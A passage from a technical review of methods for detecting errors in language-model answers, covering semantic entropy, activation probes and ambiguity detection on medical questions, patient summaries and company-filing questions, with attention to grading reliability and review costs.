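| 7 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

If each question counts once, the unrounded percentages imply that 21 of the 105 questions had one group and that the specialists approved the largest group in only 22. GPT-4o approved the largest group in at most 36 of the 105, about a third, compared with half in the full set. A random sample would rarely differ that much from the full set, so these questions may have been harder than the rest.

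The AUROC depended on who graded the answers, even on the same questions. When the number of groups alone is used as the suspicion score, the table implies an AUROC of about 0.95 with the specialists' marks and between 0.72 and 0.87 with GPT-4o's.

Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o graded badly and made semantic entropy look worse than it is. They could be right, because random grading errors pull an AUROC towards 0.5. If half of the answers are right and a share *e* of the grades is wrong at random, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. GPT-4o would then have to misgrade 22% of the answers to turn a true AUROC of 0.97 into a measured 0.76.

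But the specialists' marks may also have favoured semantic entropy. The specialists saw the answers already sorted into groups and judged whether each group's meaning matched the official answer. They evidently judged groups differently from single answers. When all ten answers formed one group, they approved the group in 90% of cases but approved the lowest-perplexity answer, which belonged to that group, in only 57%. When the answers formed three groups, they approved the lowest-perplexity answer half of the time and never approved the largest group.

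The study scored semantic entropy on the groups and perplexity on the single answers, so the 0.97 and the 0.57 measure performance on different tasks. A doctor using the system would read one answer, and the 0.97 doesn't measure how well semantic entropy predicts whether that answer is right.

The scoring rule may have added to this. The researchers counted a question as wrong whenever two groups tied for largest, even if one of them had the right answer. A 5–5 split therefore always counts as wrong, and its entropy is fairly high, at 0.69. If the rule also applied to the specialists' marks, it built part of the link between entropy and error into the labels.

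The specialists also found that GPT-4o had grouped the answers entirely correctly for only 30% of the questions. This strict standard required all answers in a group to share one meaning and each group to have a different meaning. A fifth of the questions had a single group, which is the easiest case to get right, so GPT-4o may rarely have been entirely correct when there were several groups.

Semantic entropy can still rank answers well when the groups are imperfect. If a program wrongly splits the six G12C answers into two groups of three, the entropy rises from 0.90, which was already high, to 1.31. Grouping G12C and G12D together is more dangerous, because the split becomes 9–1 and the entropy falls to 0.33. A pharmacist would worry about the same mistake if a program grouped two different doses of a drug together.

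Which differences matter also depends on the question. In one case described by Farquhar and colleagues, the program treated answers that gave only the year as different in meaning from those that gave the full date. Semantic entropy then flagged a correct answer, even though the year would probably have been enough.

### Results without expert grading

The specialist check suggests that grading errors can shift a published AUROC by 0.1 or more, in a direction that is hard to predict. Random mistakes by a judge model make a good signal look worse, but a judge that shares the signal's biases can make it look better. GPT-4o both grouped and graded the answers in the main experiment, so if it missed a medical difference between two answers when grouping, it could miss the same difference when grading.

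*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the choice of grader can matter outside medicine. Many researchers mark answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. The study compared ROUGE and a judge model with human graders on 200 answers, including many on which the two methods disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human graders, the judge model scored 0.72 and ROUGE scored 0.14.

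Replacing ROUGE with the judge model could change which signal scored higher. For a Mistral model answering questions from Google searches, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE to 0.584 with the judge, while semantic entropy's fell from 0.836 to 0.729, which put it well ahead. For a Llama model on trivia questions, the same change raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.769 to 0.832. Semantic entropy's scores changed less than those of most signals tested, but simple measures based on answer length often did about as well.

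Penny-Dimri's team also varied the marking rule, requiring all, more than half, or any of the answers in the largest group to match the official one. The AUROC of semantic entropy didn't change significantly. But GPT-4o graded the answers each time, so this test can't reveal GPT-4o's own grading errors. To measure those, researchers need to have specialists grade individual answers without seeing how a program grouped them, and then report how often GPT-4o's grades differ from the specialists'.

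*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how patients' sexual orientation and religion affect models' medical answers, calls semantic entropy the most consistently calibrated method for clinical questions and cites the obstetrics result as support. But Penny-Dimri's team measured ranking, not calibration. The other source cited, by Testoni and Calixto, did measure calibration, but on multiple-choice questions. The program could group those answers by letter, avoiding the step that failed for 70% of the obstetrics questions.

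### Errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy is 0 when all of a model's sampled answers agree, whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to detecting *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls errors that a model repeats *self-consistent errors*, and applies the term only when 15 random samples all agree with the model's most likely answer.

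In the obstetrics sample, the specialists rejected two of the 21 groups that contained all ten answers. No threshold on semantic entropy can catch those two without also withholding every unanimous right answer. More samples help only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.5 for semantic entropy on unanimous answers, which is inevitable because they all get the same score. A score based on the model's logits reached 0.62 to 0.67 on the same answers, so the logits contained some information about these errors. Later tests on company filings show that the frequency of unanimous errors varies with the model and the questions.

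The results in radiology are more worrying. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, asked two OpenAI models 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each. A medical student trained by radiologists graded the answers and referred unclear cases to the radiologists. When the researchers kept only the questions with low entropy, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it still answered 79 of the remaining 334 questions incorrectly.

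The filter worked worst on the 125 questions about what was abnormal in an image, where a radiologist would most need it. GPT-4.1 answered 12.8% of them correctly. The model's answers agreed enough for 31 of these questions to pass the stricter threshold, but only three of the 31 answers were right. Some of the other 28 may not have been self-consistent errors, because the threshold allows splits as even as 9–6.

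### The cost of repeated answers

Comparing the answers can cost more than generating them. Wienholt and colleagues put the total at about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, of which $0.11 went to generating the 15 answers and $0.61 to comparing them. The comparison cost more because they checked every pair in both directions, which takes 210 checks. With many requests running at once, the whole process took about six seconds, twice as long as a single request. Farquhar's procedure needs fewer checks because it compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

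That is cheap next to a radiologist's time, but a hospital would pay it for every question, including the easy ones.

### Estimating semantic entropy from activations

Semantic entropy is a model-internal signal only in a loose sense. Repeated sampling gives some information about the model's internal probabilities, but the discrete version uses only the generated text.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations instead. For each training question, they have the model write its most likely answer and save one hidden state. They then sample ten more answers, compute the semantic entropy and label the question "high" or "low". The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict this label from the hidden state. After training, it needs only one answer per question, so it adds almost no computation.

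A probe can be trained without anyone marking the training answers right or wrong. In the pharmacy, the nurses' past questions would be enough, and no pharmacist would have to read the replies.

The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They could do so even from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so a system could pass a doubtful question straight to a person. One of the best results, on a set of biomedical questions, may be misleading. Many of those questions called for yes or no, and such questions tend to have low entropy because there are few possible answers. A probe could score well there by recognising the type of question.

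Another experiment gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, even though it was trained without such passages.

Kossen and colleagues also compared these probes with ones trained on right and wrong answers. On the kinds of questions used in training, the two detected errors about equally well. On new kinds of questions, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model. The semantic entropy probes did not match semantic entropy computed from ten actual answers. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The grading was automatic, so the caution about judge models applies here too.

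Like semantic entropy itself, a semantic entropy probe can miss errors that the model makes consistently, because it is trained to give a low score to any question the model answers the same way every time. The pharmacists would still have to grade a sample of answers to find out how many of these errors the probe misses and to choose a threshold.

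## Reading activations for ambiguous medical questions and unsupported clinical statements

Most of the signals described so far are for judging an answer. But a model can give a harmful answer because the question left out something important, as when a nurse asks whether a patient can take ibuprofen without mentioning that the patient is on warfarin. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, trained a linear probe to detect ambiguous medical questions before the model answers them. They named it AU-Probe after *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from the question or the data, as opposed to *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from the model's own lack of knowledge.

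### Detecting ambiguous questions

To train the probe, Liu and colleagues needed clear and ambiguous versions of the same questions. They took the clear versions from three sets of medical exam questions and had GPT-4o make them ambiguous by leaving out clinical details, using vaguer words or adding a mild contradiction. One original describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, with burning on urination, and gives her temperature, blood pressure and examination findings. In the rewrite, a pregnant woman feels pain while urinating, home remedies haven't helped, and she "seems generally okay".

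The researchers ran each version through the model and saved the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer, before the model generated any text. They labelled the originals 0 and the rewrites 1, fitted a separate probe at each layer, and kept the layer that best separated the two versions. The main results used 960 training questions, but 64 were enough for the probe to beat every other method they tested.

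| Model | Best layer | AUROC, MedQA | AUROC, MedExQA | Accuracy on ambiguous MedQA | Accuracy after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 48.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.989 | 0.887 | 48.2% | 57.2% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 11 | 0.998 | 0.955 | 60.8% | 76.4% |
| BioMistral-7B | 30 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 36.4% | 41.2% |

AUROC here measures how well the probe ranks ambiguous questions above clear ones, so it does not show whether the probe can detect wrong answers. The MedExQA questions cover less common specialties and were not used in training. Semantic entropy was close to guessing, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.62, while asking the model to rate the question's clarity gave an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.83. Answering a question with the probe running took about 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for semantic entropy.

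An AUROC of 1.000 suggests the task may have been too easy. The rewrite about the pregnant woman has 37 words and no numbers, while the original has 95 words and a full set of vital signs. A classifier that counted only words and numbers might separate the versions nearly as well, but Liu and colleagues did not include one for comparison. *FinInteract* (2026), which compares activations for financial questions with and without clarifying context, warns that the difference it finds may partly reflect length and wording.

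Ambiguity that arises naturally is much harder to detect. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the table. The classifiers reached an AUROC of at most 0.73 on general questions that human annotators had labelled ambiguous or unambiguous. These weren't medical questions, but they are probably a better guide to what a hospital would see than GPT-4o's rewrites.

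### What clarification added

To measure the effect on accuracy, Liu and colleagues gave the models only the ambiguous versions. When the probe's score exceeded 0.5, they replaced the question with its clear original to simulate a user supplying the missing details. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points across the four models and three question sets, with gains ranging from 4.8 to 17.5 points.

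Since every question in this test was ambiguous, a system that always asked for clarification would have done about as well. The gain therefore mainly measures how much the missing details help, and the test doesn't measure how often the probe would trigger a request for clarification when the question was already clear. The simulated user also supplied every detail in the exam question, some of which a real patient or nurse may not know to mention. The probe gives only a score, so it can't identify which detail is missing. In one example, the system responded to a question about a rash by asking for general information, including age, medical history and current medications.

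The missing details also did not always affect whether the answer was correct. Clarification increased Qwen's correct MedQA answers by only 11 per 100 questions. Qwen answered many of the other questions correctly without the details or incorrectly even with them.

No clinician had to label the training questions, because a question counted as ambiguous if GPT-4o had rewritten it. Two annotators checked 200 rewrites and found real ambiguity in 96% of them. Answers were graded against the exams' answer keys. A pharmacy would instead need labels for whether a nurse's question lacks a detail that would change the answer. Only someone who knows the answer can judge that, so its pharmacists would have to read and label a sample of real questions.

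### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

AU-Probe flagged nearly all of the ambiguous MedQA questions given to Qwen, so Qwen's 59% accuracy after clarification is close to its accuracy on the clear originals. About 40% of the answers were still wrong, and a probe for ambiguity would not flag those questions because they are clear.

Semantic entropy has a different limitation, which is that it combines both kinds of uncertainty in one number. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) separates them by generating several clarifications of a question and having the model answer each one. In symbols, with *p_k* as the distribution of answers after clarification *k* and *p̄* as the average of the K distributions:

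H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k) + D

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that remains after clarification, and it comes from the model's lack of knowledge. D is the disagreement between the clarified versions, and this comes from the question.

Suppose a nurse asks for the dose of a drug without saying whether the patient is an adult or a child, and the model answers 200 mg half the time and 400 mg the other half. The entropy is 0.69. If the model always answers 400 mg for an adult and 200 mg for a child, the first term is 0 and D is 0.69, so the nurse can resolve the uncertainty by giving the patient's age. If the model still splits evenly between the two doses after being told the age, the first term is 0.69 and D is 0, so the age won't help and a pharmacist should answer instead. If the model always answers 800 mg, both terms are 0 even if that dose is dangerous.

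Ambiguity and lack of knowledge are rarely this easy to separate in practice, as *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges, but clinicians want different responses to each. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. The clinicians preferred to see a summary of the competing options when a case was ambiguous, and were more likely to want the system to withhold its recommendation when the model lacked knowledge.

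Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that uncertainty scores predict errors well on clear questions but poorly on ambiguous ones. For example, when asked how many levels Pac-Man has, a model can validly answer 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. A predictor based only on semantic entropy gave a 74% chance of error on this question, and adding an estimate of ambiguity reduced this to almost zero. For Qwen3-14B on the annotated questions, adding the ambiguity estimate raised the prediction rejection ratio from 0.42 to 0.51. This ratio is 0 for withholding answers at random and 1 for withholding them perfectly.

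The scoring accepts an answer that fits any valid reading of the question. That makes sense for a question about Pac-Man, but a nurse who needs a child's dose and is given the adult dose has received a wrong answer. In medicine, a high ambiguity score should therefore prompt the system to ask for details, not make it more willing to answer.

A clear question can still lack an essential fact. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes *ambiguous* requests, which have several readings, from *underspecified* ones, which have one reading but omit information needed for the answer. "Can this patient take 400 mg of ibuprofen for knee pain?" is underspecified if the patient is on warfarin, but the wording doesn't show that anything is missing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AU-Probe assesses only how a question is phrased, not whether its medical context is complete. The system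 would need the patient's medication list to detect the warfarin.

### Questions that should not get an answer

Some questions have no right answer at all, for example because they rest on a false assumption. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether signals that detect wrong answers also detect such questions. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from SelfAware, a public set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Wagner measured the confidence of each answer from its token probabilities and trained a probe on the hidden states to detect whether the question was answerable. For Gemma 2 2B, the average scores, in standardised units, were:

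| | Right answer | Wrong answer, answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability probe | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Confidence separates right answers from the rest but gives wrong answers and unanswerable questions similar scores. The probe separates out the unanswerable questions but barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so a hospital that used only the probe would release many wrong answers to answerable questions.

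Hidden states can also contain information about correctness. A second probe, trained on whether the answers were right, reached an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.59 for Qwen2.5-3B. A hospital that wants to use both probes needs graded answers to train this one and labelled questions to train the answerability probe.

The answerability probes had an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99 on SelfAware, but Wagner found that a classifier using only the words of the question reached 0.87. SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from different sources than its answerable ones and are often philosophical, so much of the difference between the two groups is vocabulary. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real Reddit questions, some of which contain a false assumption. The word classifier fell to 0.59 on CREPE, and the probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. Classifiers trained on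 answer confidence reached only 0.50 to 0.58, so the models were about as confident on questions with a false assumption as on the others.

Telling Llama-3.1-8B to look for false assumptions did not solve this, because it then challenged 57% of the sound questions as well as 74% of the false assumptions. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the probe flagged, the model challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. Giving it for the same number of randomly chosen questions led to rates of 26% and 20%. The probe helped, but the model still did not challenge more than half of the false assumptions.

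Wagner also tested a rule that releases an answer only if both its confidence and the question's answerability pass a threshold. The rule could release at most 15% of answers to unanswerable questions and at most half of the wrong answers to answerable ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, it released 12 of the 16 right answers in the test, compared with 5 for a threshold on confidence alone. The comparison is rough with so few answers, and a hospital would not accept a rule that releases half of the wrong answers.

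The medical evidence on this point is more limited. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 Indian medical exam questions and replaced the right option with one stating that there was insufficient information. Some models kept choosing a wrong option with high confidence. However, this change leaves the patient description unchanged, so the test measures whether a model notices that no option fits. *MedRedFlag* (2026) is closer to practice. It uses real patient questions and identifies their false assumptions from physicians' replies, so its labels depend on doctors' work.

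Even on ordinary questions, a model's uncertainty and its errors are partly separate. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into thousands of simpler features. In Llama-3.1-8B, 700 features were more active only when the model was uncertain, 255 only when it was confidently wrong, and 102 in both cases. The groups are not sharply divided, since only 7.5% of the 255 features stayed in their group when the researchers changed the cut-off for uncertainty. Still, the result gives some reason to train a probe directly on wrong answers when the aim is to catch confident errors.

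### Marking unsupported words in a summary

Hospitals also use models to write text that staff can check against a source, such as a summary that explains a hospital stay to the patient. One wrong drug or dose can make an otherwise accurate summary dangerous, so a single score for the whole text isn't much use. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) tried to mark the individual words that the patient's record does not support.

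Their method runs an existing summary through a model with fixed weights, without generating new text, and records the model's predictions at each token. It does this once with the hospital record in front of the summary and once without it. If the record mentions metoprolol, for example, the probability of that word might rise from 2% without the record to 40% with it. The probability of a drug that appears nowhere in the record might be 2% both times.

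The most useful feature was the change in *energy*, which is calculated from all the logits *z* at a position:

E = −ln Σ_v exp(z_v), ΔE = E(with record) − E(without record)

Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities. For example, the energy is −2.41 for logits of 2, 1 and 0 but −7.41 for logits of 7, 6 and 5. The next most useful feature was the average probability of the surrounding tokens, since an unsupported statement usually covers several words. Other features described the hidden states and the amount of attention on the record. The smaller models had 454 features in total and the largest had 886. A classifier made of many decision trees combined them into a score for each token.

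The labels came from *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Two sixth-year German medical students marked unsupported facts in 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by language models. Each student spent 12 to 18 minutes per summary, and settling their disagreements took another ten hours. In the model-written summaries, both students had independently found only 59% of the unsupported facts they finally marked.

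Xiao and colleagues trained on 80% of the summaries and tested on the rest. They mainly report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the share of flagged tokens that really are unsupported, averaged over different thresholds. Guessing scores about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the generated ones. These are the results for three of the six models:

| Model | Doctors' summaries, best other method | Doctors' summaries, Reverse Probing | Generated summaries, best other method | Generated summaries, Reverse Probing |
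|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Reverse Probing did far better than the other methods on the doctors' summaries. On generated summaries, which matter more to a hospital that wants to check a model, its advantage was smaller and almost disappeared with the largest model. Its F1 score on the generated summaries was 0.31 for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsupported tokens found. If those two shares were equal, about seven in ten flags would be false alarms and the classifier would miss about seven in ten unsupported tokens.

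Even these results may be too favourable. The 100 generated summaries cover only 20 patients, because five systems each summarised the same 20 records. Xiao and colleagues did not split any summary between the training and test data, but unless they also kept each patient's summaries together, nearly every patient in the test data would also have appeared in training. The 40 summaries by versions of Llama 2 also contain 83 of the 114 unsupported facts, so a classifier could improve its score by recognising Llama 2's style.

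The model that reads a summary does not have to be the one that wrote it. GPT-4, a closed model, wrote 60 of the generated summaries, and the models in the table read them. A hospital could therefore use an open model to check a closed model's summaries, at least when it has a record to compare them with.

Reverse Probing processed 100 summaries in about 17 minutes, compared with seven to eight hours for methods based on repeated sampling. Simpler methods took five to ten minutes but were much less accurate. The 17 minutes do not include the students' labelling of the 80 training summaries, which at their pace takes each person 16 to 24 hours, not counting discussion.

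The labels are also no substitute for medical judgement. "Unsupported" means absent from the section of the record that describes the hospital stay, and only seven of the 114 marked facts in the generated summaries contradicted that section. Hegselmann and colleagues note that unsupported facts in doctors' summaries are usually not errors, because the doctor may have known something the section leaves out. When the classifier flags a dose, a doctor or pharmacist still has to check the rest of the record to find out whether the dose is wrong.

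## Confident errors in questions about company filings

Asking a model the same question several times exposes an error only if the answers differ. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the correct knowledge. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) counted such errors in answers about company filings (the financial reports that listed companies publish) and tested whether a probe could find them.

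### Questions with a number for an answer

Wang used two public question sets. For one of them, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FinQA*, hired eleven finance professionals to write 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of large US companies, along with the calculation that answers each one. A question about Garmin, for example, asks how the number of vested shares changed from 2005 to 2006. The report's text gives their total value ($9,413 in 2006 and $8,249 in 2005), and a table gives the average value of an option ($20.01 and $9.48). The answer takes two divisions and a subtraction:

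9,413 / 20.01 − 8,249 / 9.48 = 470.4 − 870.1 = −399.7

For the other set, *TAT-QA*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) employed about 30 finance students to write 16,552 questions about tables in annual reports and the text around them. These questions are shorter, and many can be answered with a figure that appears in the report. Others need arithmetic, such as how much of Microsoft's 2018 revenue did not come from devices. The answer is $105,226 million (110,360 − 5,134), but the unit appears only in the table's header.

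Wang kept the questions that have a single number as their answer and dropped those with very long excerpts. This left about 6,100 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA. The open models Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered them. Each received the relevant excerpt, wrote out its working and ended with a number. Wang switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode to keep the comparison fair, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

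### Grading without an analyst

A short program graded each answer, accepting it if it was within 2% of the reference, either as given or after being multiplied by 100, 0.01, 1,000 or 0.001 in case the model had used another unit. For the Garmin question, it would accept anything from −391.7 to −407.7, and also −4.0 or −0.4. It would reject 400, which describes a rise instead of a fall.

More than half of the accepted FinQA answers needed the unit allowance, nearly always because the answer key had a decimal such as 0.10 and the model wrote 10%. But the program could also accept an answer in thousands that should have been in millions, which an analyst would call a serious error. Wang therefore repeated the analysis with all such doubtful matches marked wrong, and the probe's lead over the other signals stayed the same or grew.

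To measure confidence, Wang had each model answer again eight times with some randomness. An answer counted as *confident* if all eight repeats matched it and as *unsure* otherwise. These are the shares of all FinQA answers:

| Model | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% |
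| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% |

Between 5% and 19% of all answers were therefore confident and wrong. On TAT-QA the share was 4% to 7%.

Qwen was the most accurate of the three models, but about 62% of its errors were confident ones, compared with 44% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Agreement among repeated answers is therefore a much better filter for Llama than for Qwen. If a firm released Qwen's answers only when they were unanimous, it would answer 83% of the questions, and 23% of those answers would be wrong, compared with 30% without the filter. The firm would have to generate eight extra answers per question and would still release most of the errors.

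### The probe and its controls

Wang's probe reads the hidden states two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, which in Llama means layer 21 of 32. It averages them over all T tokens that the model wrote, including the working:

h̄ = (1/T) Σ_t h_t

Averaging makes sense for arithmetic because the mistake can occur at any step. The rest of the method is an ordinary linear probe trained on the right and wrong answers. Wang chose the layer and the averaging in advance. A later search over all layers found that the chosen layer was the best one for Qwen and Gemma, and that the best layer for Llama was better than the chosen one by only 0.013 AUROC.

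For comparison, Wang computed four output-level signals: the average log probability over the whole reply, the average and minimum log probabilities over the final answer, and P(True). Wang also trained a classifier on all four together, using the same labels as the probe. This makes the comparison fairer, because a probe has an advantage over signals that have never been fitted to graded answers.

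Questions about the same document all went into either the training data or the test data, because splitting them between the two raised the AUROC by up to 0.03. In a control with shuffled labels, the probe did no better than guessing, as expected.

The most informative control replaced Qwen with a copy whose weights were random. Those weights encoded nothing about finance or language, but a probe on the copy's activations still reached an AUROC of 0.625. Even random layers turn different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn to recognise the types of question that models often answer incorrectly. A probe on the real models' input vectors, which represent each token without its context, reached 0.62 to 0.67.

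A probe's AUROC on these questions should therefore be compared with about 0.63, not 0.5. The comparison is rough, because Wang ran the random-weights control on a pilot of 800 questions and gives no separate figure for confident answers.

### Results among confident answers

For confident answers, the AUROC values were:

| Question set and model | Confident errors | Best single output-level signal | Four output-level signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
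|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 861 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 74 | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 72 | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

On FinQA, the probe scored 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single output-level signal. The lead was 0.13 to 0.15 for every model, far more than chance would explain, and combining the output-level signals reduced it only slightly. So the activations contain information about confident errors that the output-level signals lack.

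The TAT-QA results point in the same direction but are much less certain. There are so few confident errors that the 95% confidence intervals for the lead include zero for Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's starts at 0.002. The probes also had only about 900 training questions on TAT-QA, compared with about 4,900 on FinQA, which may explain some of the difference.

The column "probe before the answer" shows results for a probe that reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. On FinQA, this probe achieved most of the gain. For Llama, reading the answer added only 0.002. Much of the probe's signal therefore seems to reflect that a question is risky for this model, rather than that a particular calculation has gone wrong. The signal is still useful for choosing which answers to review, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean the probe has spotted a mistake in the working.

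Wang also sorted the confident FinQA errors by type, using the finance professionals' written calculations. The examples below are possible wrong answers to the Garmin question, and the ranges cover the three models.

| Error type | Example | Share of confident errors | AUROC, four output-level signals combined | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation: right figures, wrong operation or arithmetic | 1,341, from adding instead of subtracting | 38–53% | 0.50–0.56 | 0.70–0.74 |
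| Selection: a needed figure is missing from the working | −663, from using the 2004 option value for 2005 | 27–38% | 0.57–0.69 | 0.66–0.76 |
| Sign | 400 | 11–12% | 0.47–0.61 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Scale | −40 | 3–4% | 0.68–0.73 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Abstention | "The filing does not give this figure" | 4–10% | 0.84–0.96 | 0.83–0.98 |

The probe had its largest advantage on computation and sign errors, which together make up about half or more of the confident errors. A reader could easily miss these mistakes, because a wrong calculation can contain all the right figures. The probe had no consistent advantage on scale errors. Every method detected the abstentions easily, and removing them changed the probe's lead by only about 0.01.

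The probe's advantage shrinks when a model is visibly unsure. On those answers, the probe beat the best single output-level signal by 0.05 to 0.06 on FinQA, but the combined signals beat the probe on TAT-QA for all three models. Across all FinQA answers, the probe scored 0.76 to 0.79. Agreement among the eight repeats scored 0.82 for Llama, compared with the probe's 0.76, but only 0.65 for Qwen.

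### Reviewing 200 answers out of 1,000

An analyst can read only so many answers, so Wang asked how many errors each signal would catch within a fixed review budget. Out of 1,000 FinQA answers from Qwen, 301 are wrong. Suppose an analyst reviews the 200 most suspicious ones and recognises every error among them:

| Ranking used | Errors caught | Errors released | Share of the 800 released answers that are wrong |
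|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 241 | 30% |
| P(True) | 111 | 190 | 24% |
| Four output-level signals combined | 114 | 187 | 23% |
| Probe | 135 | 166 | 21% |
| Perfect ranking | 200 | 101 | 13% |

The probe catches 45% of the errors, compared with 37% for P(True), or 24 more errors for the same number of reviews. But a fifth of the released answers are still wrong. Even a perfect ranking would leave 13% wrong, because there are more errors than the analyst has time to review. No error signal can make this model safe to use with a review budget of 20%, so the firm would need a more accurate model or a larger budget. With 300 reviews, the probe would catch 58% of the errors, and about 18% of the released answers would still be wrong.

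Most of the errors that reach the user are confident ones. Qwen makes about 186 confident errors per 1,000 answers. The probe catches 40% of them and P(True) catches 23%, so about 112 still reach the user even with the probe.

The gain also depends on the model. For Gemma, the probe caught 44% of all errors within the same budget, compared with 32% for P(True). For Llama, it caught 38%, no more than the combined output-level signals and only slightly more than P(True)'s 36%. However, it caught 26% of Llama's confident errors, compared with 7% for P(True). A firm that uses a model like Llama could therefore skip training a probe unless it cares mainly about confident errors.

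Real analysts would miss some of the errors they read. When Chen and colleagues had two outside finance professionals answer 200 FinQA questions, their answers matched the answer key 91% of the time on average. The question writers earned about $2 per question, or $35 per hour, which implies about three and a half minutes per question. At that pace, 200 reviews would take over 11 hours.

A firm might hope to save those hours by having the model check its own answers. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, tried this on FinQA with three open models, and a general instruction to check and revise made all three slightly less accurate. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 63.2% to 62.8%. The problem is that a second pass also damages answers that were right. If *m* is the share of content that is wrong, *f* the share of wrong content that a revision repairs and *d* the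 share of right content that it damages, the expected gain is

G = m·f − (1 − m)·d

Revision is worthwhile only when *m* is greater than *d* / (*f* + *d*). On FinQA, Guo and colleagues applied their repair method to every answer and measured an average *f* of 6.8% and an average *d* of 8.1%. At these values, revision is worthwhile only where at least 54% of the content is likely to be wrong.

Wang's probe could find such answers, since about 68% of the 200 most suspicious ones are wrong. But revising all 200 would produce only about four more right answers if the same rates applied, far fewer than an analyst would correct. Guo and colleagues did better by predicting which answers to revise, pointing the model to the relevant passage and limiting what it could change. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 66.4%. Their method also learned from thousands of graded answers, so it still needed labels.

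### Moving the probe to the other question set

A probe trained on FinQA does not work well on TAT-QA, even though both question sets ask for figures from financial reports. Training on one set and testing on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16 across the three models. On the new questions, the transferred probe usually did worse than output-level signals such as P(True) and log probability, which a firm can use without any training.

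The cause is unclear. The version of TAT-QA that Wang used has no step-by-step calculations, so Wang could not check whether its errors are of different types. One possibility, based on the probe that reads only the prompt, is that a probe partly learns which kinds of FinQA question tend to go wrong, which would help little with different questions.

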